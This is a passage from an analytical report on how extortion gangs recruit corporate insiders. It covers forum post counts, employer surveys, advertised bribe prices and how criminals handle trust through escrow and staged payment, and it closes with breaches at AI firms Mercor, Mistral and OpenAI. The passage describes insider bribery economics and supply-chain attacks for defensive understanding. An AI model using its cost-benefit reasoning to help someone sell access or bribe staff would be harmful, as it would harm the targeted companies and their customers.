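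Telegram's bans are another possible explanation. In January 2026, Flashpoint expected criminals to move to Signal and other services after Telegram banned many illicit groups. Telegram had also begun to cooperate more with the police. Freedom of the Press Foundation (2025) reports that Telegram fulfilled only 14 requests from US authorities for users' details in the first nine months of 2024, then far more in the last three. Both changes may have pushed some recruitment out of sight, but they came too late to explain most of the fall, since unique posts had already dropped to about 1,230 a month in the first half of 2023.

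The series is therefore consistent with a surge in 2022 followed by a lower, fairly steady level. It does not suggest that public recruitment has kept growing, but it does not cover recruitment through private messages.

### Most posts concern fraud, and many come from sellers

Most of these posts come from insiders offering their services rather than from criminals looking for an employee. According to TechRadar, insiders wrote about 75% of the unique posts in July 2026, which leaves at most about 280 from anyone else. Flashpoint (2023) found that offers from insiders also made up most of the activity in the third quarter of that year, and BetaNews reported the same for early 2024.

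Some of the sellers are not insiders. Flashpoint's *2021 Intel Wrap-Up* attributed a sharp rise that autumn largely to scammers, who hoped to take money from people willing to pay for an insider. The scammers often reused the same pictures and videos as supposed proof. Flashpoint's analysts could not verify the claims they collected in October 2026.

Most posts offering or seeking insiders concern fraud. In 2021, 89.8% of the people posting offered or wanted insiders at mobile phone companies, mainly for fraud. SIM swaps are the main reason for the interest in phone companies. Flashpoint (2023) found that phone companies, financial firms and retailers accounted for 93% of activity in the first half of 2023.

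The mix of industries has since widened. In October 2026, retail led with 192 unique posts, followed by telecommunications with 108, finance with 101 and technology with 69. Another 428 posts could not be tied to an industry. Even so, Flashpoint wrote that much of the activity aimed to recruit insiders for fraud.

In 2025, insiders in telecommunications offered their services most often, but criminals seeking access most often asked for people in technology. Extortion groups might have made some of those requests. Flashpoint saw such groups offering employees money that year, but it did not say how often.

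The share of these posts linked to extortion is therefore unknown, and probably small. Leaving out every SIM-swap post could exclude relevant ones, since Lapsus$ used SIM swaps to break into companies. But the count is a poor measure of how often ransomware gangs approach office workers, because so many of the posts offer false refunds or hijacked phone numbers.

### Why other researchers count so few

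Other companies publish much smaller samples, which analysts can check post by post. Help Net Security and Pogorelec describe two samples from Intel 471. BetaNews' *Cybercriminals recruit malicious insiders via the dark web* describes one from the security platform NordStellar. Flashpoint's notable posts from October 2026 are a comparable sample.

| Sample | Size | Posts or records seeking an insider |
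|---|---|---|
| Intel 471, 2025 | 41 posts | 19 |
| Intel 471, report covered in October 2026 | 85 records | 45 |
| NordStellar, 12 months | 25 unique posts | 25 |
| Flashpoint's notable posts, October 2026 | 15 posts | 7 |

Flashpoint's total for 2025 is more than 2,000 times Intel 471's. Flashpoint's figures for October 2026 show how such a gap can arise within a single company. It started with 9,731 posts. Removing repeats left 927, and its analysts considered 15 of those notable, or about one in 650 of the original posts. Only seven of the 15 were requests for an insider.

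If October was typical, Flashpoint would find about 84 notable recruitment posts a year, which is much closer to Intel 471's 19 and NordStellar's 25. One month is little data for an annual estimate, but it suggests that the companies differ mainly in what they count. They also search different places. Flashpoint found most of its October posts on Telegram, while NordStellar counted posts on the dark web, the part of the internet that can be reached only with special software.

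The small samples are better evidence of what criminals ask for than of how often they ask. NordStellar found many posts seeking staff at social media and cryptocurrency companies. In Intel 471's later sample, transport came up most often, in 19 leads, followed by technology with 17 and telecommunications with 15. Criminals wanted transport workers to locate, hold or reroute shipments, which again points to fraud and theft. Intel 471's figures do not measure how common insider threats are in each industry.

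Researchers cannot confirm a post's claims just by reading it closely. In September 2025, one person claimed to have bribed an employee of an Indian company for access to more than 2.3 million customer records. Intel 471 recorded this as a claim. The bribe may have been real, or the person may have been trying to cheat a buyer.

NordStellar and Intel 471 both believe that much recruitment happens in private. The Tesla, DemonWare and Medusa approaches were all private, so a count of public posts would have missed them. Such counts also include scams and fraud, so nobody knows whether they are too high or too low overall.

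### The survey behind the 65% claim

A survey of employers could in principle detect private offers. The best-known figure comes from *The Rising Insider Threat* (2022) by Hitachi ID, which sold software for managing employees' logins and access. The same survey also appears under the company's later name, Bravura Security.

Between 7 December 2021 and 4 January 2022, the research firm Pulse surveyed 100 North American IT and security executives for Hitachi ID, all at companies with more than 5,000 employees. Pulse asked, "Have you or your employees been approached to assist in aiding ransomware attacks?" Sixty-five said yes, 27 said no and 8 were unsure.

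Pulse had asked 100 executives a similar question a few months earlier, and 48% said yes. According to Byrd (2021), in *Survey*, 73% of that sample came from organisations with more than 10,000 employees. The earlier question was narrower, asking whether criminals had approached them "directly" to help in "planning" attacks. The later figure was 17 percentage points higher, which Hitachi ID wrongly called a 17% increase. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap between two random samples of 100, but the change in wording could have produced it, and nothing indicates that the samples were random.

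An executive could truthfully answer yes if one employee had ever received one message. Email was the most common channel, named by 59% of those who reported an approach, and a single mass mailing like the DemonWare one could reach many companies. So the result does not mean that criminals had approached 65% of employees. Security Magazine made this mistake with the earlier survey when it reported that criminals had approached 48% of "business employees and leaders".

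Kroll made a different mistake by writing that criminals had contacted the employees between 7 December and 4 January, which is when Pulse collected the answers. The question had no time limit, so the approaches could have happened at any time before the survey.

The other answers give more reason for doubt. Of the 65 executives who reported an approach, 49% said their company had been a victim of ransomware, compared with 38% of the full sample. By subtraction, about 6 of the other 35 (17%) said the same. Gangs may have recruited at companies they later attacked, but executives may also have counted messages that arrived during an attack. LockBit was displaying its recruitment notice on encrypted computers at the time, so its victims' staff could have seen an offer without being singled out.

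About two-thirds of the 65 said that they or their employees had reported the approach to federal law enforcement. That would be around 44 reports from just 100 companies. Before this result appeared, the ransomware researcher Jon DiMaggio had asked why such widespread recruitment had not led to more known cases and arrests. He told SC Media that the earlier 48% was probably inaccurate or based on executives' perceptions (*Are cybercriminals actively recruiting your employees to attack you with ransomware?*). Allan Liska of the intelligence company Recorded Future said he had not seen a big rise in ransomware attacks that began with an insider. Even a spokesperson for Hitachi ID said the figure had caught the company's attention because it was so high.

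The survey is reasonable evidence that many security executives at very large companies believed they had seen such an approach by early 2022. It cannot show how many approaches were serious, how many employees accepted, or how common such approaches are almost five years later.

### Did one in eight workers sell a login?

A newer British survey asked about employees' own behaviour. Cifas, a fraud prevention organisation, found that 13% of employees had sold their login details to a former colleague in the past year "or know someone who has". The title of the Cifas publication, *One in eight workers (13%) admit to selling company logins* (2026), overstates this result, because someone who had only heard of a colleague doing so would also count towards the 13%. If one seller had 12 colleagues who knew about it, all 13 people could truthfully say yes.

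The sample was 2,000 UK employees at companies with more than 1,000 staff, according to Help Net Security's *Your coworker might be selling company logins, and thinks it’s fine*. This was much larger than the Hitachi ID survey's sample, but the question was about former colleagues, not criminal gangs. It covered one of five scenarios, which also included faking references and secretly working for a competitor, Rowe writes in *Cifas on workplace fraud trends*.

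Cifas also asked whether selling access was justifiable. Three-quarters of employees said it was completely unjustified, and 13% said it was justifiable. The share who called it justifiable rose to 32% among senior managers, 43% among top executives and 81% among business owners. The figure for business owners is hard to take seriously, because a survey of employees at large companies is unlikely to include many of them. The subgroup may have been tiny, or some people may have answered carelessly.

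The Cifas survey suggests that a minority of workers see little wrong with selling a login to a former colleague, and an extortion group might find some of them receptive. But Cifas did not ask about helping a stranger attack the company, which is very different.

### How often investigators find a bribed employee

Most publishers of these figures sell protection against insiders. Flashpoint and Intel 471 sell monitoring of criminal forums, Hitachi ID sold access controls, and Cifas offers training and other services against insider fraud. Their commercial interest is a reason to distrust their headlines more than their raw counts, since Flashpoint's own numbers are the best evidence against rapid growth.

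Incident responders also sell security services, but their figures come from actual breaches. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) attributes 6% of its 2025 investigations to malicious insiders, up from 5% in 2024. These percentages cover only cases where Mandiant could tell how the intruder got in. Most of these insiders were North Korean IT workers. Mandiant also found evidence of criminals bribing employees or contractors for their logins, but does not report how often this happened.

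North Koreans made up the majority of the insiders, so all others accounted for less than half of the 6%, which gives the estimate of at most about 3%. That estimate covers every kind of attack, not only extortion, and includes insiders who acted alone. By comparison, software flaws accounted for 32% of cases and deception by phone for 11%.

Other data on breaches separate recruited insiders even less clearly. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that insiders were behind 14% of the cloud breaches Mandiant investigated, but not how many of them had taken a bribe. According to SpyCloud (2026), Verizon's 2026 report found that people inside the organisation were involved in 12% of more than 22,000 breaches, down from 18% a year earlier. Verizon's category also includes employees who made mistakes. Insider cases rose slightly in one data set and fell in the other, but neither change shows whether bribery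 became more common.

Investigators probably miss some bribes, because a sold password looks much like a stolen one. Mandiant generally classifies a case as stolen credentials if the first sign of the intruder is a valid login, and such cases made up 9% of its total. Even if all of them involved a bribed employee, which is very unlikely, bribery would account for only about 12% of the cases in which Mandiant knew how the intruder got in.

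## Does the deal pay for the gang and for the employee?

Bribing an employee can make sense for a gang that owes nothing until the victim pays a ransom. The employee then carries most of the risk. About four in five victims refuse to pay, the gang may keep the employee's share, and an employee who is caught can lose far more than the bribe was worth.

### What criminals advertise

In *Cyber Criminals Are Recruiting Insiders in Banks, Telecoms, and Tech*, the security company Check Point found that criminals typically offered $3,000 to $15,000 for one-time access or a specific piece of information. Recent listings named Coinbase, Binance and other cryptocurrency firms. ITPro's *Cyber criminals recruiting insiders at specific organizations* dates the research to late 2025. The table lists Check Point's other figures and some from the TrendAI study.

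| Service | Advertised price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One-time access or specific information | $3,000–$15,000 | Check Point |
| Help from staff at a cloud provider | Up to $10,000 | Check Point |
| SIM swaps | $10,000–$15,000 | Check Point |
| Customs checks or shipment manipulation | $500–$5,000 | Check Point |
| Regular help from inside a Russian tax office | $1,000 a week | Check Point |
| Lifting a ban on a social media account | $1,000–$7,000 | TrendAI, in ITPro |
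| Uploading tracking data at FedEx | $1,000 a day | TrendAI, in ITPro |
| A login for a government-linked platform | A few hundred dollars | TrendAI, in ITPro |

These are advertised prices, not payments. A criminal can advertise $15,000 without having the money, and a seller can advertise an insider who doesn't exist. In August 2026, for example, someone offered the services of two supposed insiders at DoorDash and T-Mobile. ZeroFox's *The Underground Economist* (2026) calls the seller "untested".

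The share of each price that would reach the employee is also unclear. TrendAI found that criminals market account unbans through reseller programmes, so middlemen probably keep part of the $1,000 to $7,000.

The few payments on record are smaller than the advertised sums. Phone-shop staff reportedly received as little as $500 to $1,000 for SIM swaps, less than a tenth of Check Point's figure. Recruiters reportedly offered Coinbase's support agents up to $2,500 each, which is below Check Point's range. The comparisons are inexact because the SIM-swap figures are several years apart and the Coinbase agents earned so little that a recruiter may not have needed to offer more. But both suggest that recruiters pay what an employee will accept, which can be much less than the access is worth to the recruiter.

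### How the Tesla gang would have divided $4 million

The Tesla case is the only one with something like a budget for a whole attack. All the figures in the U.S. Department of Justice affidavit come from Kriuchkov, the recruiter, and the FBI knew most of them only secondhand, from the employee.

| Recipient or cost | Amount | Share of the expected ransom |
|---|---|---|
| The gang's boss | $2 million | 50% |
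| The employee | $1 million | 25% |
| Custom malware | $250,000 | 6.25% |
| Kriuchkov | $250,000 | 6.25% |
| Unexplained | $500,000 | 12.5% |
| **Expected ransom** | **$4 million** | **100%** |

The missing $500,000 may have been for other members. Kriuchkov mentioned a hacker who specialised in encryption, and an associate negotiated with the employee by phone. Some of the money could also have covered the cost of turning bitcoin into cash. But the figures may come from different versions of the deal. Kriuchkov gave the boss's share on 17 August, and said a day later that the gang had cut his fee from $500,000. With his original fee, the gap would be only $250,000.

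The Tesla employee's quarter of the ransom matches the highest share Medusa offered the BBC's Joe Tidy. However, Medusa would have owed Tidy a share only if the BBC paid, whereas the Tesla employee was due $1 million once he had transmitted the malware. A gang that kept this promise would have spent $1.25 million on the employee and the malware even if Tesla refused to pay. It would have needed about a 31% chance of collecting a $4 million ransom to break even.

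Few gangs could count on that in 2026. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of incidents in the third quarter ended without a payment. A 20% chance of $4 million is worth $800,000, which is $450,000 less than the gang would have spent. Victims paid more often in 2020, so the plan may have looked better at the time. But Kriuchkov said victims usually bargained the price down and only one had paid the full initial demand. He also said the gang had never offered an inside helper as much. The promise makes most sense if the gang was unusually confident or did not intend to keep it.

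An employee who accepts a share of the ransom instead of a fixed fee takes on the risk that the victim won't pay. The median payment among Coveware's clients in the third quarter of 2026 was $400,000, so the shares that gangs have quoted, from 10% to 25%, would come to between $40,000 and $100,000. If only one victim in five pays, such an offer is worth between $8,000 and $20,000 on average, even if the gang keeps its word. That is close to the fixed sums Check Point found, so a share advertised as a fortune may be worth little more than $15,000 in cash. The comparison is rough because gangs that recruit insiders tend to want large companies, which may pay larger ransoms. Using Coveware's average payment of just over $1 million and the same one-in-five rate, a 25% share would be worth about $51,000.

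### Why neither side can trust the other

The employee may do the job and never be paid, and the gang may pay someone who does nothing or is working with the police. Neither can enforce the deal in court, because it is an agreement to commit a crime.

Criminals often cheat each other. Sophos' *The scammers who scam scammers on cybercrime forums part 1* found that they had lost more than $2.5 million to scams on three forums in 12 months. In the most common scam, according to The Record's *On hacking forums even the scammers aren't safe*, a buyer or seller disappears after receiving the goods or the money.

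Even a gang's regular partners may complain of being cheated. In a forum post translated by the security company Gurucul, an affiliate of the Qilin ransomware group accused it of cutting him out of a ransom and demanded about $48,000. He said he had attacked 14 targets in six weeks. According to the post, Qilin had explained that only 2 deals in 20 get paid. If that is accurate, a share of one of its ransoms would be worth half as much as the estimates above suggest. The affiliate could at least warn other criminals. An employee who complained in public would be confessing to a crime and would probably lack the reputation among criminals to be believed.

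Forum administrators settle disputes in place of courts. But they exclude ransomware deals, as the title of PortSwigger's *Too hot-to-handle ransomware excluded from scheme* indicates. These deals became especially risky for administrators after the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which disrupted fuel supplies in the eastern United States. The exclusion may be incomplete, since Medusa proposed making its deposit for Tidy through a forum in 2025.

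Criminals and employees have four main ways to reduce the risk of being cheated, and each leaves part of the problem unsolved.

An advance protects the employee only up to the amount paid. An advance large enough to reassure a nervous employee also gives them a reason to take the money and not do the work. This problem caused the deadlock in Nevada, where the gang eventually promised about 1% of the price in advance and then failed to send it.

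In **escrow**, a third party holds the money so that neither side controls it during the deal. Sophos' *The scammers who scam scammers on cybercrime forums part 2* explains that this third party, often called a guarantor, usually takes a commission and releases the money when the buyer confirms delivery. The practice is common. The security company Kaspersky found that 14% of business messages on the dark web between 2020 and 2022 mentioned such an intermediary, according to B2B Cyber Security's *Darknet without honor*.

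But the employee then has to trust the guarantor. Sophos found scammers impersonating guarantors, and ReliaQuest, another security company, describes a dispute about a trusted guarantor's conduct that also involved a ransomware group. The gang could also deny that the access had worked. Escrow suits a fixed price better than a share of the ransom, which nobody can deposit before the victim pays.

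**Staged payment** divides the job into smaller steps, so each side risks less at a time. It works best when the two sides want to keep dealing with each other. A fraudster who needs another customer record next week has a reason to pay for this week's. A ransomware gang may need the employee only once, and then has little reason to pay the last and largest instalment after the attack. The employee also commits a crime by completing the first step, which the gang can threaten to expose if the employee tries to stop.

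**Proof of access** helps the gang. An employee can show sample data or a picture of an internal system, as the CrowdStrike employee did with his screenshots. This is evidence that the access is real, though a thief with a stolen login could also produce a convincing sample. It doesn't show that the employee will finish the job. The employee risks detection by producing the sample and may be giving away what the gang wanted to buy.

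Paying an advance, using escrow or starting with a harmless step does not protect the gang from an informant. The Tesla employee could have gone along with any of these while the FBI listened.

An employee who meets a recruiter on Telegram has few ways to tell whether the recruiter is reliable. In *Uncovering the Trust Signals Supporting Telegram's Cybercrime Economy*, Ricaldi, Marjanov and colleagues searched 1.1 million messages from 167 criminal communities for signs of reliability such as escrow, free samples and recommendations from other users. In a sample of 300 messages, those selling something averaged 0.70 such signs, compared with 0.09 in those giving something away, which suggests that sellers use them to win customers. But a simulated visitor who read recent messages saw only about five signs in each community, and warnings about scammers were rare. The researchers could not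 check whether any of the signs were genuine.

### When would accepting pay?

Suppose an employee cares only about money. Accepting an offer pays only if:

chance of payment × payment > chance of getting caught × loss if caught

The loss includes future wages, legal costs and whatever value the employee puts on time in prison. The inputs below are invented, because nobody has measured how often gangs pay insiders or how often employers and police catch those insiders.

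Suppose an employee is promised $1 million, has a 50% chance of receiving it, and would lose $3 million if caught. The expected payment is $500,000. The expected loss equals that amount when the chance of getting caught is one in six, or about 17%. If the chance is any higher, the employee loses money on average.

If an employee is offered $15,000, again with a 50% chance of payment, and would lose $150,000 if caught, the break-even chance of getting caught is 5%. The employee risks a much smaller sum but needs to be much more confident of escaping, because the offer is a tenth of the loss instead of a third.

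A bribe's size therefore matters less than how it compares with what the employee could lose. A Coinbase support agent reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year. If a conviction cost such an agent ten years' wages, or $50,000, a guaranteed payment of $2,500 would also break even at a 5% chance of conviction. By this test, $2,500 would tempt that agent as strongly as an uncertain $15,000 would tempt someone with three times as much to lose.

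The result is sensitive to the chance that the victim pays. If the employee receives the $1 million only when a victim pays, and one victim in five does, the break-even chance of getting caught drops from 17% to under 7%. The test also slightly overstates the employee's gain because it assumes that someone who gets caught keeps the bribe. Angelo Martino did not keep his, because authorities seized about $10 million in assets from him. If the employee would lose the bribe, the break-even chance in the first example falls from one in six to one in seven.

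Several influences on a real decision don't appear in the test:

- **Debt.** Ryan Goldberg told the FBI he joined the BlackCat attacks to get out of debt. Someone in that position may value quick money far more than the same sum later, and may feel there is little left to lose.
- **Resentment.** An employee who wants to hurt the company may treat the damage as part of the reward. One advertisement that Check Point found urged readers to "escape the endless work cycle", which appeals to frustration as well as greed.
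- **Coercion.** Once a gang can expose or threaten an employee, refusing also has a cost. A bad deal can then look better than the alternative.
- **Misjudged risk.** An employee acts on the chance of getting caught as they imagine it. Recruiters try to make it seem small, as Kriuchkov did when he said that the gang's first inside helper still had his job.

Honesty and loyalty make employees less likely to accept an offer. The Tesla employee turned down a promised $1 million and asked the FBI for nothing, so no calculation of whether the deal paid would have predicted what he did.

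### What the Silent Ransom chats show about failed recruits

In early October 2026, an unidentified person published thousands of internal messages from Silent Ransom, the group that sends impostors into law offices. *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending 'agents' into US law firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that the group recruited these impostors through paid Telegram advertisements that looked like ordinary job listings. In February 2026, the group's apparent leader estimated that only one recruit in ten was usable.

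The other nine failed. Some took the group's money and disappeared, while others backed out at the office entrance. The group sent some recruits on paid test assignments, a form of staged payment. Its members worried that agents would steal from them or go to the FBI, and discussed tracking the agents. They also proposed a "punishment" group to intimidate agents and others suspected of cheating, but Martin found no evidence that they carried this out.

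The messages seem at least partly genuine. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, linked addresses in the archive to known extortion by the group but would not vouch for everything in it. Palmer reports that researchers at Check Point also qualified their analysis of the files with the words "if authentic".

The group could easily afford the waste if its own records are roughly right. *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files* (Paganini, 2026) puts the claimed total at $207 million from 27 law firms in six months. That is about $7.7 million per firm, more than seven times the average payment in Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2026. The group may have exaggerated, though Coveware had seen a few law firms pay very large sums earlier in the year. At a hypothetical $1,000 per recruit, finding one usable agent would cost only $10,000.

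Coveware calls these intrusions "physical insider attacks", but the agents were outsiders who had to get into an office by deception. The leader's estimate is therefore a poor guide to employees, and it's hard to say whether it would be too high or too low for them. Employees already have access and don't have to bluff past a receptionist, so fewer might fail at the last moment. Many of the agents may also have dropped out when they discovered what the job was, whereas someone who answers an open advertisement for insiders knows from the start. But employees have more to lose than strangers looking for casual work, and the gang can't easily replace them, since each company has a limited number of people with the right access.

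The estimate also came from one member's impression, and he didn't say what he counted as usable. The need to approach several people to find one who will do the job does carry over. A failed approach hurts a gang more when the person is an employee, because anyone who refuses can warn the target. Suppose nine employees of one company refuse for each one who accepts, and each of the nine has a 10% chance of reporting the approach. The chance that at least one reports it is about 61%. A gang would probably lose the element of surprise before it found its insider, unless it spread its approaches across many companies.

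### Bribes compared with bought access

A gang can often avoid this risk by buying access to a network from a broker, at a price that varies widely between markets. The average asking price on five criminal forums was $113,275 in the second half of 2025, up from $2,726 a year earlier, according to Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026). Most of that jump probably comes from a change in Rapid7's sample rather than in what gangs pay, because Rapid7 had added two forums, and one of them, DarkForums, had by far the highest prices. Among the forums in both samples, prices rose sixfold on Exploit and halved on BreachForums.

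RAMP, an invitation-only forum used by ransomware affiliates, is a better guide. Sellers there asked almost $6,400 on average for access to companies with an average claimed revenue of about $440 million. About a third of the access on sale came with administrator rights over a company's network, which few employees have. Cheaper access is easy to find. In the second half of 2024, 39% of offers cost between $500 and $1,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market*, and Flashpoint's average for early 2026 was $439. But SOCRadar's *2026 Dark Web Price Index* (2026) found that access prices were rising as brokers turned to larger companies.

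At advertised prices, an insider costs about as much as good access from a broker. RAMP's average falls within Check Point's range of $3,000 to $15,000. The $1 million promised at Tesla was more than 150 times RAMP's average, which is hard to justify if the gang only needed a way in. Like an insider, a broker can cheat the gang, by selling access that has stopped working or that another gang has already bought, but the gang doesn't have to tell the broker what it plans to do.

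The comparison changes when a gang wants data that an employee can look up. If Coinbase's support agents received the alleged total of $500,000 in bribes, the criminals paid about $7 for each of the 69,500 customers affected. SOCRadar puts the price of common personal records, such as phone numbers and addresses, at around $1 to $4. The Coinbase records cost more, but they included identity documents, and everyone in them was a customer of a cryptocurrency exchange. The records were probably worth the extra few dollars each to criminals who planned to impersonate Coinbase and ask its customers for money.

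## What have extortion groups taken from AI companies so far?

By December 2026, extortion groups had said they took internal code and personal records from AI companies, and perhaps details of how AI labs train their models. There appears to be no public case of a group holding a leading lab's model weights for ransom. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that make up an AI model, and anyone who has them can run the model with suitable software and hardware.

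The two main cases, at the data company Mercor and the French developer Mistral AI, began with a supply-chain compromise, in which attackers reach a company through tampered software or a supplier it trusts. No public account of either theft mentions a bribed employee. US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 over a recording device hidden at the company, but they have not linked him to an extortion group.

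| Case | Way in | Material taken | Demand | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor, March–April 2026 | Tampered LiteLLM software | Up to four terabytes, according to the hackers | Data put up for auction, with no ransom figure made public | None reported |
| Mistral AI, May 2026 | Tampered TanStack software on a developer's device | About 450 code repositories, according to the hackers | $25,000, from Mistral or any other buyer | None reported |
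| OpenAI, May 2026 | The same campaign, through two employees' devices | A limited set of credentials | None reported | None reported |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | A recording device in a conference room | Unknown | None reported | An employee, according to prosecutors |

### Mercor and the labs' training methods

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Nolan (2026) reports that Mercor confirmed a breach and called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected by an attack on LiteLLM, free software that connects applications to AI services.

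A hacking group called TeamPCP carried out that attack. It tampered with Trivy, a widely used security scanner, which gave it the credentials of a LiteLLM maintainer. In late March it used them to publish two versions of LiteLLM with hidden code that collected passwords and access keys. These versions were online for only about 40 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). But developers download LiteLLM millions of times a day, so the infected versions could still have reached many companies.

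A group calling itself Lapsus$, which may not be the original, then claimed to have copied up to four terabytes of data from Mercor. It isn't clear how the group got the data, and Mercor did not answer Fortune's questions about the claim. Security researchers believe the group was working with TeamPCP, which had publicly said it wanted to work with ransomware and extortion gangs. If so, TeamPCP acted much like an access broker, and its partner didn't need to bribe an employee.

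The group published samples that appeared to include workplace messages, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest that the group had some of Mercor's data, but cannot confirm how much. The Next Web lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents, citing the hackers and court filings. The filings may partly repeat the hackers' claims, since a class action against Mercor began on 1 April, within days of the attack. If the figures are right, nearly three-quarters of the stolen data was recordings and identity documents. The plaintiffs say the breach put more than 40,000 people at risk of identity theft.

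Mercor worked for several competing developers at once, and the labs were worried that a smaller part of the data might reveal how each of them selected and labelled training data and planned its training. A rival could collect similar data itself, but would find it harder to work out those methods.

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. The Next Web bases its account of the risk to training methods largely on Wired's reporting, and it does not report that any lab had confirmed losing them. Meta's pause shows that the company took the risk seriously, but it is not evidence of what the hackers had.

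It is also unclear whether the hackers made money from Mercor. They offered the data at auction, but neither Nolan nor The Next Web reports a payment, and no ransom payment by Mercor has been confirmed. Lenta.ru's *Группировка Lapsus$* (2026) reports that Lapsus$ announced in July that it was disbanding, under a headline saying that it had earned enough, but even if that were true, it would not show that Mercor had paid.

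Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor lost Meta's business because of the breach, but by July it was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion.

### Mistral's code, on sale for $25,000

In May 2026 TeamPCP ran another campaign, which security researchers call Mini Shai-Hulud. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* counts more than 170 tampered packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and two on PyPI, its Python equivalent. Many belonged to TanStack, a collection of free tools for building websites.

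Mistral was one of many victims of the TanStack supply chain attack. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) reports that the attack affected a developer's device, and that a worm, a self-spreading program, led to the release of tampered versions of Mistral's software packages. Mistral removed these within about three hours. The npm versions didn't work because they relied on a missing file, but the PyPI version could steal credentials from customers who used it.

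A few days later TeamPCP advertised about 450 of Mistral's internal repositories, the folders where developers keep a project's code. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* describes a listing for roughly five gigabytes of files that covered training, fine-tuning, testing and running models. TeamPCP asked for $25,000, promised to sell to only one buyer, and threatened to publish everything if nobody bought it within a week. It also invited Mistral to buy the files, which made the sale an extortion attempt.

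Mistral confirmed only part of this. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, the company said the attackers had compromised a system for managing its code and briefly contaminated some of its packages. It said the affected data was not part of its core code repositories, and that the attackers had not reached its hosted services, users' data, or research and testing environments. In its own advisory, Mistral said its infrastructure was not affected and did not mention stolen repositories.

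These statements do not establish how much TeamPCP took. Mistral acknowledged that the attack affected some data, but did not confirm the 450 repositories or say what was in them. TeamPCP provided no samples. The repository names looked like those of real engineering projects, and one seemed to refer to a bid for work with the drug company Pfizer, but names are much weaker evidence than the files themselves.

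The listing does not appear to have included the weights of a large model. Five gigabytes across 450 repositories averages about 11 megabytes each, a plausible size for code. A fairly small model with seven billion weights would take up about 14 gigabytes at the common two bytes per weight.

### Why so cheap?

The $25,000 price for 450 repositories, about $56 each, was low by the standards of extortion. Coveware's clients paid a median ransom of $150,000 in the same quarter. TechNadu's *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach* calls the figure a "BIN", or "buy it now" price, at which a seller will end an auction immediately. TeamPCP was willing to consider lower offers.

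One possible reason is that the files were not very valuable, which would fit Mistral's statement that its core code was safe. Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models, so a thief may find fewer secrets there than at a lab that keeps its models closed.

The files may also have been valuable but hard to sell. A buyer could not inspect them before buying and would have to trust a criminal's promise not to sell them again. Few criminals would know how to use code for training AI models, and a legitimate competitor would risk a lawsuit by using it.

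TeamPCP may have wanted a quick sale. It had attacked many projects at once and may not have wanted to spend weeks negotiating over one. The threat to give the files away suggests that the group also wanted publicity.

TeamPCP asked Mistral for $25,000 for the files, the same price a stranger would have paid. Extortion usually works because the victim values secrecy more than anyone else values the data. By not asking Mistral for more, TeamPCP either gave up the chance of a much larger ransom or judged that there was no such chance.

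A gang that expected to earn $25,000 could not afford to bribe many people. Paying one insider $15,000, the top of Check Point's range for one-time access, would use up 60% of that, and the CrowdStrike employee's alleged fee would have used up all of it. But Mistral's code is a poor guide to what a gang might pay for access to a leading lab's weights, because weights are a different kind of asset.

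### OpenAI's smaller loss

The same campaign also affected OpenAI. OpenAI reports in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the malware reached two employees' devices and, through them, a limited number of internal code repositories. It says the attackers copied some credentials but no other information or code. The company found no evidence that they had reached its production systems, intellectual property or customers' data, and it mentions no ransom demand.

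The repositories also held code-signing certificates, like those that Lapsus$ took from Nvidia. OpenAI found no malware signed with its certificates but replaced them, and Mac users had to update their apps by 12 June. The company had already started rolling out settings that would have blocked the tampered software, but the two devices did not have them yet.

The two employees unknowingly gave the malware access to internal code. A bribed employee could also have pointed out the valuable files, but a bribe usually gives access to one company, while TeamPCP reached OpenAI, Mistral and many other organisations in a single campaign.

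### The recording device at OpenAI

No public evidence links the best-known recent accusation against an AI lab's own employee to extortion. According to the main account, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on about 30 September, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI believed that someone had installed it two days earlier.

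On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. They allege that security cameras recorded him near a meeting room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it or join meetings there. Those meetings often covered confidential research, product plans and dealings with governments. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI's security staff later found a similar recorder in a bag that also contained his wallet.

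These are allegations, and Alfozan is presumed innocent. His lawyer at the time said they seemed wholly out of character. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

Neither the Justice Department's description of the charge nor press accounts of the complaint mention an extortion group, a ransom demand or a bribe. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) notes that prosecutors had not alleged a motive or said that a foreign government directed the engineer. But the Justice Department's counterintelligence section helped with the case, which suggests that officials considered espionage a possibility.

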